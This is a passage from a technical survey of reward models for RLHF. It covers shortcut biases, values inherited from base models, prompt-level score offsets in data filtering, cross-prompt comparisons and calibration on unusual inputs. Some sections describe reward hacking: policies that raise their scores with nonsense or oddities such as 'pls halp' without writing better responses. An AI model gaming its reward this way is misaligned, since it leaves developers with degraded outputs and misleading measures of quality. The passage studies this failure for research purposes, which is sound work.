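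The reward models also relied too much on simple rules for unseen comparisons. They favored longer responses and ones that complied with the request, and had to memorize the exceptions. In PRISM, the comparisons with the highest memorization scores tended to be ones where the person had chosen a very short response, sometimes a single word.

These rules are shortcuts in the sense used earlier. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) adds an agreeable tone and flattery to the list.

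A reward model can do badly when such surface features are misleading. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model based on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts comparisons by difficulty. Its accuracy was 91.3% on the easy comparisons but only 41.3% on the hard ones, where surface features are a poor guide to quality and guessing would give 50%.

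They then changed how much each training pair counted. During training, they removed surface features such as formatting and wordiness from the chosen response, and if this changed the gap between the scores a lot, they reduced the pair's weight. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose to 50.0% and stayed almost the same on the easy ones, at 91.1%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. When the researchers instead set the weights once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on the hard comparisons fell to 38.5%.

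Changing the weights on the pairs, while keeping the same comparisons and labels, measurably changed a real reward model. But a shortcut depends on which features go with winning, which is different from how common those features are. The PRISM models, for example, learned whose style people preferred, and this doesn't require learning how many responses each language model had contributed.

### What does a reward model inherit from its base model?

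Researchers can test a reward model on every possible response if each response is a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3 family. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and most ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

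Two reward models from the same developer produced very different scores. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suggest that these words appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected responses. If so, the low scores come from the comparisons, not the base model.

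Among the ten models, those with the same base model tended to rank tokens more similarly. But the effect of the base model was weak once the researchers took RewardBench rank into account. Base model and RewardBench rank are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-ranked models all used Gemma.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined the difference more closely using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (achieving one's own goals) and communion (relationships with others). Across 54 versions of the prompt, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. The effects were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average,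 the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

The same pattern was present before any reward training. The researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns as answers. Llama ranked the agency words higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked the communion words higher. This was true of both the pretrained models and the versions trained to follow instructions.

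They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. As with DPO's implicit reward, this uses the log-ratio of two models' probabilities for a response. For very rare tokens, however, the ratio can be huge even though neither model would ever write them. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average probability:

½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. Of the 85,517 tokens that the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest value. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model.

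The ten public reward models differed in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons, loss and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two models was largest at the start of training, shrank during the first few thousand steps, and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through.

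In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the difference, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's models showed a large difference even after more than 630,000, although their training included a term to preserve the ability to generate text, and this term may also have preserved the bias.

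The difference may last because the comparisons barely constrain some scores. Few annotators have compared "love" with "freedom" as a one-word answer, so the comparisons provide little evidence about which should score higher. The network still has to score both words, and without that evidence, the scores depend largely on the representations it started with. This would also explain why more comparisons reduce the difference. The researchers trained small add-on matrices instead of all the network's parameters, which may have made the inherited differences last longer.

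A language model calculates the probability of "love" from its hidden state before that word. A standard reward model calculates the score from the hidden state at the end of the response, using a new output layer, so it does not simply copy the base model's probabilities. It more likely inherits an association between the question and certain ideas.

### Do scores track word frequency?

A more direct test is to check whether common words score higher. In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues compared scores with how often words occur in written and spoken English. They did this for three prompts, first directly and then with a control for how positive or negative each word is. The table shows how many of the ten reward models gave significantly higher scores to more common words:

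| Prompt asks for | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The control matters because positive words are more common in English. With it, most of the apparent frequency effect disappeared for "best". For "worst", a preference for negative words would work against a frequency effect, yet eight models still scored common words higher. The researchers compare this to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things they have seen often. They suspect the preference for common words comes from the base models.

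There are other possible explanations. Many rare words would be strange answers to any of these questions, and annotators may prefer familiar words because they are easier to understand. Controlling for sentiment removes neither effect. A better test would compare words that differ in frequency but that people consider equally good answers.

Even if the effect is real, frequency is only one of several influences on the scores. The Gemma-based model gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", a word a writer invented in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The reward models' highest-scoring tokens were mostly meaningful answers. When the researchers ranked tokens by the probabilities of fine-tuned language models instead, very common tokens such as "The" and "A" came too high for the ranking to be useful.

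A bias towards common words is also different from knowledge of how common they are. Suppose a score were the quality of a word plus 0.2 times the natural logarithm of its frequency. A word a thousand times more common than another would gain about 1.4 points. But a score of 4 could belong to a common word of moderate quality or to a rare and excellent one, so no one could recover the frequency without already knowing the quality. The network's hidden states may contain more information about frequency than the score does, because they come from a language model, but the score reduces them to a single number.

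The study used the frequency of words in general English, but detecting unusual inputs would also require the frequency of responses in the comparison data. A response that repeats "the" forty times contains only the most common word in English, yet it would be extremely rare among the responses that annotators see.

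## Can scores be compared between prompts?

The comparison loss does not constrain the prompt offset, but a trained network has a particular offset for every prompt. Developers who filter data by score rely on these offsets. The offsets may be arbitrary, or they may reflect how good the responses to a prompt tend to be, or something irrelevant such as the prompt's length.

### How much do scores vary between prompts?

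*Poolwise* measures the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts. In the earlier example, one model gave the responses to prompt A scores of 4 and 3, and the responses to prompt B scores of 1 and 0. The difference between the mean scores, 3.5 and 0.5, accounts for about 90% of the variance. If the model had scored both pairs 1 and 0, none of the variance would have been between prompts, but its predictions within each prompt would have been the same.

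The researchers used six released reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score responses from two datasets, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, with four responses each. One annotator rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, and its ratings combine those of three annotators. The last column of the table shows results from an experiment described below.

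| Source of the scores | Training labels | Between-prompt share, HelpSteer2 | Between-prompt share, HelpSteer | Change in helpfulness of selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Comparisons | 53% | 56% | −0.333 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1) | Comparisons | 45% | 65% | −0.264 |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 64% | 61% | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 51% | 49% | −0.128 |
| URM | Ratings | 34% | 58% | −0.150 |
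| DPA | Ratings | 57% | 45% | −0.066 |
| Human annotators | – | −1% | 26% | – |

(The estimate allows for chance differences between prompts, which is why it can fall slightly below zero.)

On HelpSteer2, the models' scores differ a lot between prompts, but the human ratings hardly do. The gap is less clear on HelpSteer. There, noise in a single annotator's ratings lowers the share of the variation in human ratings that lies between prompts. Correcting for this noise gives a share of 32% to 55%, depending on how reliable the annotators are assumed to be. The two datasets differ in who wrote the responses, who rated them and how, so comparing them doesn't show why the human shares are so different. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the responses to a prompt one after the other, so they may have judged each response partly against the other one.

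A large share isn't necessarily a fault, because applying the same increasing function to all scores can change the share without changing which responses a filter keeps. The researchers removed the score differences between prompts to find out whether those differences were useful.

### What happens when a developer removes the differences?

For each HelpSteer prompt, the researchers generated twelve new responses with two small language models. They subtracted the mean score of these twelve from the score of every original response to the prompt. This keeps the order of the responses within each prompt and removes most of the difference in score level between prompts. They then kept the 454 highest-scoring responses, 30% of the pool, and looked up their human ratings.

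With the original scores, the selected responses had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the means lowered helpfulness for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The size of the loss follows from a simple identity:

change in mean rating = share of responses replaced × (mean rating of newcomers − mean rating of those they replace).

For Skywork V2, the subtraction replaced half the selected responses. The new responses had a mean rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, so the mean rating of the selection fell by 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65), or 0.33. The new selection took fewer responses from the prompts with the best candidates and more from those with the worst.

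The original mean scores therefore contain useful information about quality, even in the three models trained only on comparisons. The loss doesn't require this, but it can happen because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. When labelers prefer relevant answers to irrelevant ones, the network learns to give irrelevant answers low scores. If all four responses to another prompt are irrelevant, the network will give all four low scores, even though nobody compared them with responses to any other prompt.

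Subtracting the means also lowered the share of selected responses that followed the instructions on IFEval, a test whose instructions can be checked by a program, by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, the selected summaries contained less of the expected content for five of the six models and slightly more for ArmoRM. Two commercial language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated the HelpSteer responses directly, and subtracting the means made their selections worse by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

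The original offsets may still be wrong. Dividing the places among prompts better could have raised the selection's mean rating by another 0.36 to 0.48 points while keeping the original order within each prompt. Perfect ordering within prompts would have added only a further 0.04 to 0.06 points. Some of this gain is unattainable because the ratings are noisy. The researchers also fitted several formulas for correcting the scores to half the prompts, but none clearly improved the selection on the other half.

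Better filtering may not lead to a better language model either. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained one language model on data selected with the original scores and another on data selected with the adjusted scores. The two selections overlapped little, yet neither model clearly beat the other. The judges' verdicts often depended on the order of the two responses, so the test could have missed a real difference.

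Offsets can also distort rankings of language models that have answered different prompts. In each of 20 random assignments, five language models answered different mixes of prompts and were ranked by mean score. Depending on the reward model, 0 to 12 of these 20 rankings differed from the ranking based on all prompts. Subtracting the prompt means didn't clearly help here.

### Can training supply the missing level?

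The same paper tests whether a reward model gets better at filtering when its training data include the average rating for each prompt. For the responses to one prompt, let eⱼ be the score of response j minus its rating, and let ē be the mean of these errors. The usual squared-error loss then splits into two parts:

average of eⱼ² = average of (eⱼ − ē)² + ē².

The first part measures errors in the differences between responses, and the second measures the error in the prompt's mean score. Suppose four responses have ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the model scores them 2, 1, 1 and 0. The model has learned the differences exactly, but its mean score is two points too low, so the first part is 0 and the second is 4.

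The researchers trained three versions of the same model on four-response groups from 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. The first version used the full loss. The second also had a target for each prompt's mean score, but the target was the mean rating of some other prompt. The third dropped the second part of the loss. All versions used the same starting weights, data order and settings, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds at two model sizes. They tested the models on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping 30% of the responses:

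| Target for the prompt's mean score | Selected helpfulness, 1.7 billion parameters | Pairwise accuracy | Selected helpfulness, 0.6 billion parameters | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mean rating | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Another prompt's mean rating | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At the larger size, using the correct means as targets improved selection by 0.118 points over using no target (confidence interval 0.072 to 0.160). It also improved selection by 0.111 points over using the wrong means, so the improvement comes from the information in the target and not just from having one. The version without a target was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt but worse at filtering, so a developer who chose between these models by pairwise accuracy would pick the worse filter.

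The slight advantage in ranking disappeared when the researchers trained on pairs from HelpSteer2. The version without a target had a pairwise accuracy of 65.0%, and the version with correct means had 68.1% and also selected better responses. All three versions used settings chosen for the full loss, which may have favored that loss. The researchers lost the weights of two sets of models after scoring. When they retrained models with the same settings, the versions ranked in the same order for selection, but the new models ordered 15 to 19% of pairs differently from the originals.

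### Do the offsets come from the prompt or from the responses?

All responses to a prompt may score highly because of the prompt itself, or because the responses share a feature, such as their subject or style. To separate these explanations, the researchers scored every response again after replacing its prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." The response was then the reward model's only source of information about the original prompt.

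The scores still clustered by original prompt. With the fixed instruction, 44 to 59% of the variance on HelpSteer2 lay between prompts, about the same range as before. Much of the clustering can therefore arise from the text of the responses alone.

But most of the useful information disappeared. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts, but −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The drop is plausible because an answer can only be helpful in relation to a request. One weakness of the test is that a detailed answer to "Please respond." is a strange input, and the models may score it unpredictably.

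The researchers also paired responses with randomly chosen wrong prompts. Scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, and a response scored higher with its own prompt than with any of four wrong ones in 88 to 99% of cases. So the models do use the prompt to judge whether a response fits.

Even the original correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 overstates how well the models judge a prompt's general level, because the scores and the ratings come from the same four responses. When the researchers took the mean score from two responses and the mean rating from the other two, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlate at only 0.38, which puts a low ceiling on the models' correlation. On a set of Reddit posts, where votes on comments served as ratings, the models' correlation was 0.00 to 0.09, although the votes on the two halves correlated at 0.54. The offsets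 that help on HelpSteer may therefore be of little use on other data.

Some score differences between prompts look like bias. All 17 reward models tested on single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts gave lower scores to responses when the prompt was longer than the median, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings barely differed between the longer and shorter prompts.

If the offsets depend on the prompt in a regular way, a developer can predict them before seeing any responses. *Expected reward prediction, with applications to model routing* (Hasanaliyev et al., 2026) predicts a prompt's mean reward from an embedding, a vector that represents its text. *Poolwise*, which cites that work, ran a similar test on its own data. A linear model using prompt embeddings explained 7 to 31% of the variance in mean scores on new prompts. For three of the reward models, it explained 38 to 53% on the prompts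 used to fit it, so much of the fit did not carry over to new prompts.

A prompt's mean reward combines two quantities:

mean reward = offset + average quality of the responses.

Predicting the sum doesn't separate its two parts. This doesn't matter for routing a prompt to the best language model, because the offset is the same for all the models. The prediction also doesn't estimate how common the prompt is, since a rare prompt can have a high mean reward if the language models answer it well.

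### Removing prompt effects in reinforcement learning

Chaojie Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-Template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, learn an offset for the prompt template during RLHF and subtract it before they train the policy. This doesn't conflict with the finding that subtraction harms filtering, because reinforcement learning on fixed prompts has the same best policy with or without the offset.

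*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also discards the scale of the scores. It replaces each score with a calibrated reward, the probability that the response outscores a random response to the same prompt from the starting model, with ties counted as half. "Calibrated" here refers to a response's rank among alternatives, not to the accuracy of predicted probabilities.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write each of four responses to a prompt:

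| Response | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Calibrated reward, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4 | 10.3 | 0.875 |
| Second | 3 | 10.2 | 0.625 |
| Third | 2 | 10.1 | 0.375 |
| Worst | 1 | 10.0 | 0.125 |

Every response to prompt B has a higher raw score than any response to prompt A, and the gaps between the responses to A are ten times as large as those between the responses to B. With β = 1, the optimal policy for the raw scores would write the best response 2.7 times as often as the second-best for A, but only 1.1 times as often for B. With calibrated rewards, the ratio is 1.28 for both prompts.

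Balashankar and colleagues prove that maximizing the calibrated reward with the usual KL penalty gives the best trade-off between the policy's win rate against the starting model and its distance from that model. They also report that calibration reduces reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without writing better responses.

The average calibrated reward of the starting model's responses is 0.5 for every prompt. A threshold of 0.7 would keep roughly the top 30% of those responses for each prompt, even one whose responses were all poor. This is fine for a policy that must answer every prompt, but a data filter can leave a prompt out altogether, and to decide when it should, the developer needs to know whether any of the responses are good.

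### Ratings and satisfaction labels

Absolute ratings are the most direct way to supply this information. HelpSteer2 has both ratings and preferences for the same responses, and Zhilin Wang and colleagues (2024) used it in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to compare training on the two kinds of label. *Poolwise* made a similar comparison by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs and using them to filter HelpSteer responses:

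| Training target | Helpfulness of selected responses | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3.222 | 68.1% |
| Difference between the two ratings | 3.162 | 65.0% |
| Preference, Bradley-Terry loss | 3.042 | 66.8% |
| Preference, with the rating difference as a margin | 3.072 | 66.8% |
| 1 for the chosen response, 0 for the rejected one | 3.054 | 62.9% |

Ratings produced the best selection, 0.18 points better than the Bradley-Terry loss. The two methods differed much less in how well they ranked responses to the same prompt.

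The last row shows that fixing the offset isn't enough to make scores comparable between prompts. The loss used there fixes the offset by penalizing any shift in the scores. But the average target is 0.5 for every prompt, whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible, so the labels contain no information about the overall quality of a prompt's responses. As a result, the filter was hardly better than the one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

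The ratings helped even though human ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly vary between prompts. This means no prompt reliably gets better responses than another, but the two responses to a prompt can still both happen to be good. The model can then learn from their ratings what good responses have in common, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss only uses the differences between the two.

Annotators can use the same rating scale differently, and a coarse scale can hide real preferences. In the 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, the preferred response had the higher helpfulness rating in 82% of cases, the same rating in 16% and a lower one in 2%. A model trained only on the ratings would not learn which response was preferred in the tied pairs.

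Developers can also infer quality from how users react. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained WildReward-8B on satisfaction labels derived from people's interactions with language models, with the aim of making scores comparable between prompts. They used ordinal regression, which predicts ordered categories. In a common form of this method,

P(satisfaction above level k) = σ(r(x, y) − tₖ),

where the thresholds tₖ are the same for all prompts. Adding a constant to the scores for one prompt changes these probabilities, so the labels determine the offset.

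In *Poolwise*'s test on HelpSteer, the responses WildReward-8B selected had a mean helpfulness of 3.24. The six main models ranged from 3.20 to 3.33, so training for comparability brought no visible advantage there. Satisfaction may be the wrong measure for comparing responses between prompts, because a user may be pleased with any correct answer to an easy question but unhappy with the best answer a chatbot could give to a request for a diagnosis.

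### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators can also compare responses to different prompts, and each such comparison can link two separate pieces of the comparison graph. If labelers have already connected the responses within each of InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts, 32,999 comparisons between prompts could join all the pieces and leave only one free constant. Because labels are noisy, estimating each score separately would take far more comparisons, but a network can learn from fewer than that because it shares parameters across prompts.

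Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that comparing responses to different prompts can produce more accurate labels than comparing responses to the same prompt. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger. Two responses by one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, whereas responses to different prompts differ more on average because some prompts get better responses than others.

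Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and annotators choose the better of two responses with probability σ(gap in quality). They label 67.5% of pairs correctly. If the average quality of responses also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, comparing responses to different prompts doubles the variance of the gap and raises the share of correct labels to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing responses to different prompts increases this share for any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of quality, if the probability of a correct label rises with the gap at a decreasing rate.

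When two responses differ greatly in quality, the label gives little information about how large the gap is. The paper's error bound for score differences contains the factor 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the first response wins. The factor is 4 for an even pair and about 101 if one response wins 99% of the time. The paper therefore recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

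In the experiments, six language models wrote responses to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The researchers trained small reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between responses to the same prompt or between responses to different prompts chosen at random. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses. The models trained on comparisons between prompts chose better responses. Their advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

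An existing reward model labeled all the pairs, with added noise, so these results don't show that people can make such comparisons. If that model learned from ordinary comparisons, its labels for responses to different prompts would depend on an offset for each prompt that its training didn't determine. Best-of-n sampling doesn't depend on a reward model's offsets, so the experiments test whether the new comparisons improve ranking within prompts, but not whether the resulting scores are comparable between prompts.

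Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected 2,000 human comparisons, some between responses to the same prompt and some between responses to different prompts. The prompts were Reddit posts to summarize and questions from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one example, someone asks why their dog keeps scratching, and the response suggests that the cause may be dry skin and recommends a bath. Someone else asks for chili recipes, and the response says it has no experience in cooking. Each response had lost to another response to its own prompt. When annotators compared these two responses, they preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

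When annotators compared responses to different prompts, they preferred one of the two 71% of the time even if both had won or both had lost the comparisons within their own prompts. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators preferred the winner only about half the time. They preferred the loser in 19% of these comparisons and judged the two equal in 28%. A win within a prompt is therefore a poor guide to how good a response is compared with responses to other prompts.

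To train language models on these labels, Bansal and colleagues developed joint preference optimization (JPO). It resembles DPO but uses the probability of the prompt and response together:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(x₁, y₁) / π₀(x₁, y₁)] − β log[π(x₂, y₂) / π₀(x₂, y₂)]),

where the annotator preferred response y₁ to prompt x₁ over response y₂ to prompt x₂. A joint probability is the probability of the prompt times that of the response given the prompt. If the two prompts are the same, their probabilities cancel and JPO becomes DPO.

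The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a language model, and measured how often its responses beat the reference responses in the datasets. JPO's win rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's for summaries and 3.3 points higher for dialogue. But JPO trained on both kinds of comparison, so it had about twice as much preference data. With equal amounts of data, its advantage on summaries was 4.2 points. ChatGPT both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so part of the improvement may reflect its particular preferences. The win rate, like best-of-n sampling, only compares responses to the same prompt.

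### Is there a right answer to such a comparison?

To compare a good summary with a good recipe, an annotator needs to know what "better" means. It could mean that a response does its own task better, is more useful to the person who asked, or does a task that matters more. An excellent answer to a trivial question would win by the first meaning but might lose by the other two. Each meaning implies different prompt offsets, and if annotators mix them, the scores will be a compromise between them.

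Bansal and colleagues chose the first reading when they asked ChatGPT which response better answered its own instruction. They acknowledge that some comparisons remain difficult, such as when one instruction asks for a fried rice recipe and the other asks for help stealing a neighbor's wifi. The first calls for help and the second for a refusal, and annotators may favor one kind of response regardless of quality. Bansal and colleagues suggest pairing similar instructions, which would make the comparisons easier. But if the prompts fell into unconnected groups, each group would still have its own free constant.

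Agreement between annotators gives some idea of how serious the problem is:

| Data | Agreement, same prompt | Agreement, different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Helpfulness questions | 70.1% | 68.8% |

Agreement was lower when the responses answered different prompts, but only slightly lower for the helpfulness questions, so people can evidently make many of these judgments fairly consistently. This doesn't show that a single scale exists for all prompts, because agreement on randomly paired questions is weak evidence about pairs as different as a poem and a proof. The lower agreement also casts doubt on Sun and colleagues' assumption that accuracy depends only on the gap in quality. If comparing different tasks is harder in itself, the extra mistakes could cancel the benefit of wider gaps.

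### Why none of these labels teaches frequency

Ratings, satisfaction labels and comparisons between prompts can all fix the offset, but they fix it according to the value of a response and not according to how common the prompt is. With ratings, for example, the squared-error loss is lowest when

r(x, y) = E[h | x, y],

the average rating h that annotators give to this response to this prompt. Suppose two prompts each have a response with an average rating of 3, and one prompt occurs a thousand times as often as the other. Both responses should score 3, because frequency isn't part of the target. The same is true of satisfaction labels and of comparisons between prompts, where the probability of drawing the two prompts is a separate factor in the likelihood, as p(x) was before.

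JPO may look like an exception because its loss contains the probability of the prompt. But training changes that probability according to people's preferences. If the preferences follow Bradley-Terry scores r(x, y) that are comparable between prompts, the best-fitting model satisfies

π(x, y) ∝ π₀(x, y) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The four responses have scores of 4 and 3 for prompt A and 1 and 0 for prompt B. If the starting model gives each prompt-response pair a probability of one quarter and β = 1, the trained model gives prompt A a probability of 95%, up from 50%, because A has better responses.

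The offset is the only part of the scores that could encode how frequent each prompt is without raising the loss, and training on ratings fixes it. With ratings, adding log p(x) to every score would make the scores of the two responses rated 3 differ by log 1000, or 6.9 points, which would raise the loss.

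## How do scores behave on unusual inputs?

A reward model gives a score to any text, including a page of random words or a summary that repeats one phrase forty times. The comparison loss depends only on the pairs in the dataset, so the score of a response outside the support of the training distribution doesn't affect it. That score depends on how the network generalizes from the texts it was trained on.

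Suppose all the training responses have between 50 and 200 words, and the labels fit a score that rises by 0.01 per word. The longest responses then score 1.5 above the shortest. A network that continues this line scores a response of 5,000 words 48 points above one of 200 words, which means it predicts that people would almost certainly prefer the longer one. A network whose score levels off after 200 words fits the same labels equally well, so the architecture, the initialization and the course of training determine which of the two networks results.

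### What the architecture does far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of classifier extrapolates in the first way. A ReLU network, built from units that output either zero or their input, divides the input space into regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays within one region, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. The differences between the outputs then grow in proportion to the multiplier, and the probability of the top class approaches 1. The only exception is a region where two classes have identical slopes, which the researchers consider very unlikely in a trained network.

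Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, doesn't change this limit, but using a radial basis function network does. Each output of such a network is a sum of bumps centered on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps fade to zero, so the classes become equally probable.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values are bounded. Text inputs are bounded too, because they consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many language models also rescale the last hidden state before the output layer, which limits the score that a linear layer can produce. A reward model's scores therefore don't have to keep growing on strange text. But the comparison loss doesn't make the gaps between scores shrink on such text, as they would in a network built from bump-shaped functions.

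### Low average error, bad policy

Strange responses matter even if they are rare in the data, because training a policy to maximize the scores can make them common. Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt have a true quality of 0, and the reward model correctly scores them 0. One response in 10,000 is nonsense with a true quality of −10, but the reward model scores it 10. The average error is only 0.002. Pairwise accuracy falls by about 0.02 percentage points, because only about 0.02% of pairs contain exactly one nonsense response.

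If the starting policy writes responses with the same frequencies, the earlier formula gives the optimal policy by multiplying each probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling. With β = 1, nonsense makes up 69% of the optimal policy's responses, and the average quality of all its responses is −6.9. With β = 2, nonsense makes up 1.5%, and the average quality is −0.15. The reward model and its test results are the same in both cases.

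In general, if the average error is ε, the error on a response with probability p can be as large as ε/p. In the example, this limit is 0.002/0.0001, or 20, which matches the actual error. A small enough ε limits the error on any response above a given frequency, but for any fixed ε, a rarer response could have a larger error. In 2024, Fluri and colleagues called this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is the quality lost compared with the best policy. They proved that a low enough error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions allow a mismatch.

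As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty in their summarization project, the reward model's scores for the policy's summaries kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less. The heavily optimized summaries scored well even though they contained oddities such as triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

A drifting policy doesn't always find such mistakes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and compared the rewards with an answer key for all 25,600 answers in each run. Throughout 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers didn't earn more. But these questions had correct answers, and 100 steps may not have moved a small model far from its starting point.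 The result doesn't show that a reward model trained on human comparisons would be as reliable.

### Accuracy and confidence on translated text

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how a reward model behaves on unfamiliar text. The researchers tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, based on the language model DeBERTa, on Stiennon's summary comparisons, which were in English like the model's training data. To make unusual inputs, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time, and kept the original labels.

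To measure calibration, they took the larger of σ(d) and σ(−d) as the model's confidence, where d is the difference between the two scores. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. For example, if a model is 80% confident about 100 comparisons and gets 70 right, the error for that group is 10 percentage points.

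| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, over three times as much as translating the prompts did. Results were similar across the three languages, with accuracy between 65.2% and 66.4% when only the responses were translated. The translation program may have introduced mistakes, some of which could have changed which summary was better.

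The researchers also created a gradual shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. With a 25% chance of a change per word, "can be fixed or not" became "can be trombidiid or not" in a sentence about a relationship. They repeated each test with ten sets of random changes.

For slightly scrambled responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. For heavily scrambled ones, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on ordinary text. Scrambling the prompts had much less effect. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than the researchers expected. Results for translated text resembled those for text in which each word had a 15% chance of being changed.

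A reward model can be well calibrated on heavily scrambled text without detecting that the text is unusual. When both summaries are scrambled, the model may give them similar scores, which puts its confidence close to 50%. If its choices are also right about half the time, its calibration is nearly perfect. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the original labels may not apply to such text. If only one summary in a pair is scrambled, the two scores could still differ widely.

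Newer models can be much better calibrated on ordinary benchmarks. *WildReward* (2026), the paper on the model trained with satisfaction labels, reports a calibration error below 3% on the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench. The researchers first converted each score gap d into a confidence with σ(a·d + b), where a and b are fitted constants. LeVine and colleagues used the raw gaps, so the two error rates aren't comparable. Keeping only the half of comparisons with the widest gaps raised WildReward's accuracy to 87%. The gap is therefore useful on that benchmark, but the same a and b apply to every text. If a gap of 1 corresponds to 75% accuracy for English summaries and 65% for translated ones, no choice of a and b can give the right confidence for both.

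### A detector made from the scores

LeVine and colleagues also tried to recognize unusual inputs from the scores alone. They adapted the energy score, a method for image classifiers, by treating the two responses as classes:

S = −log[exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

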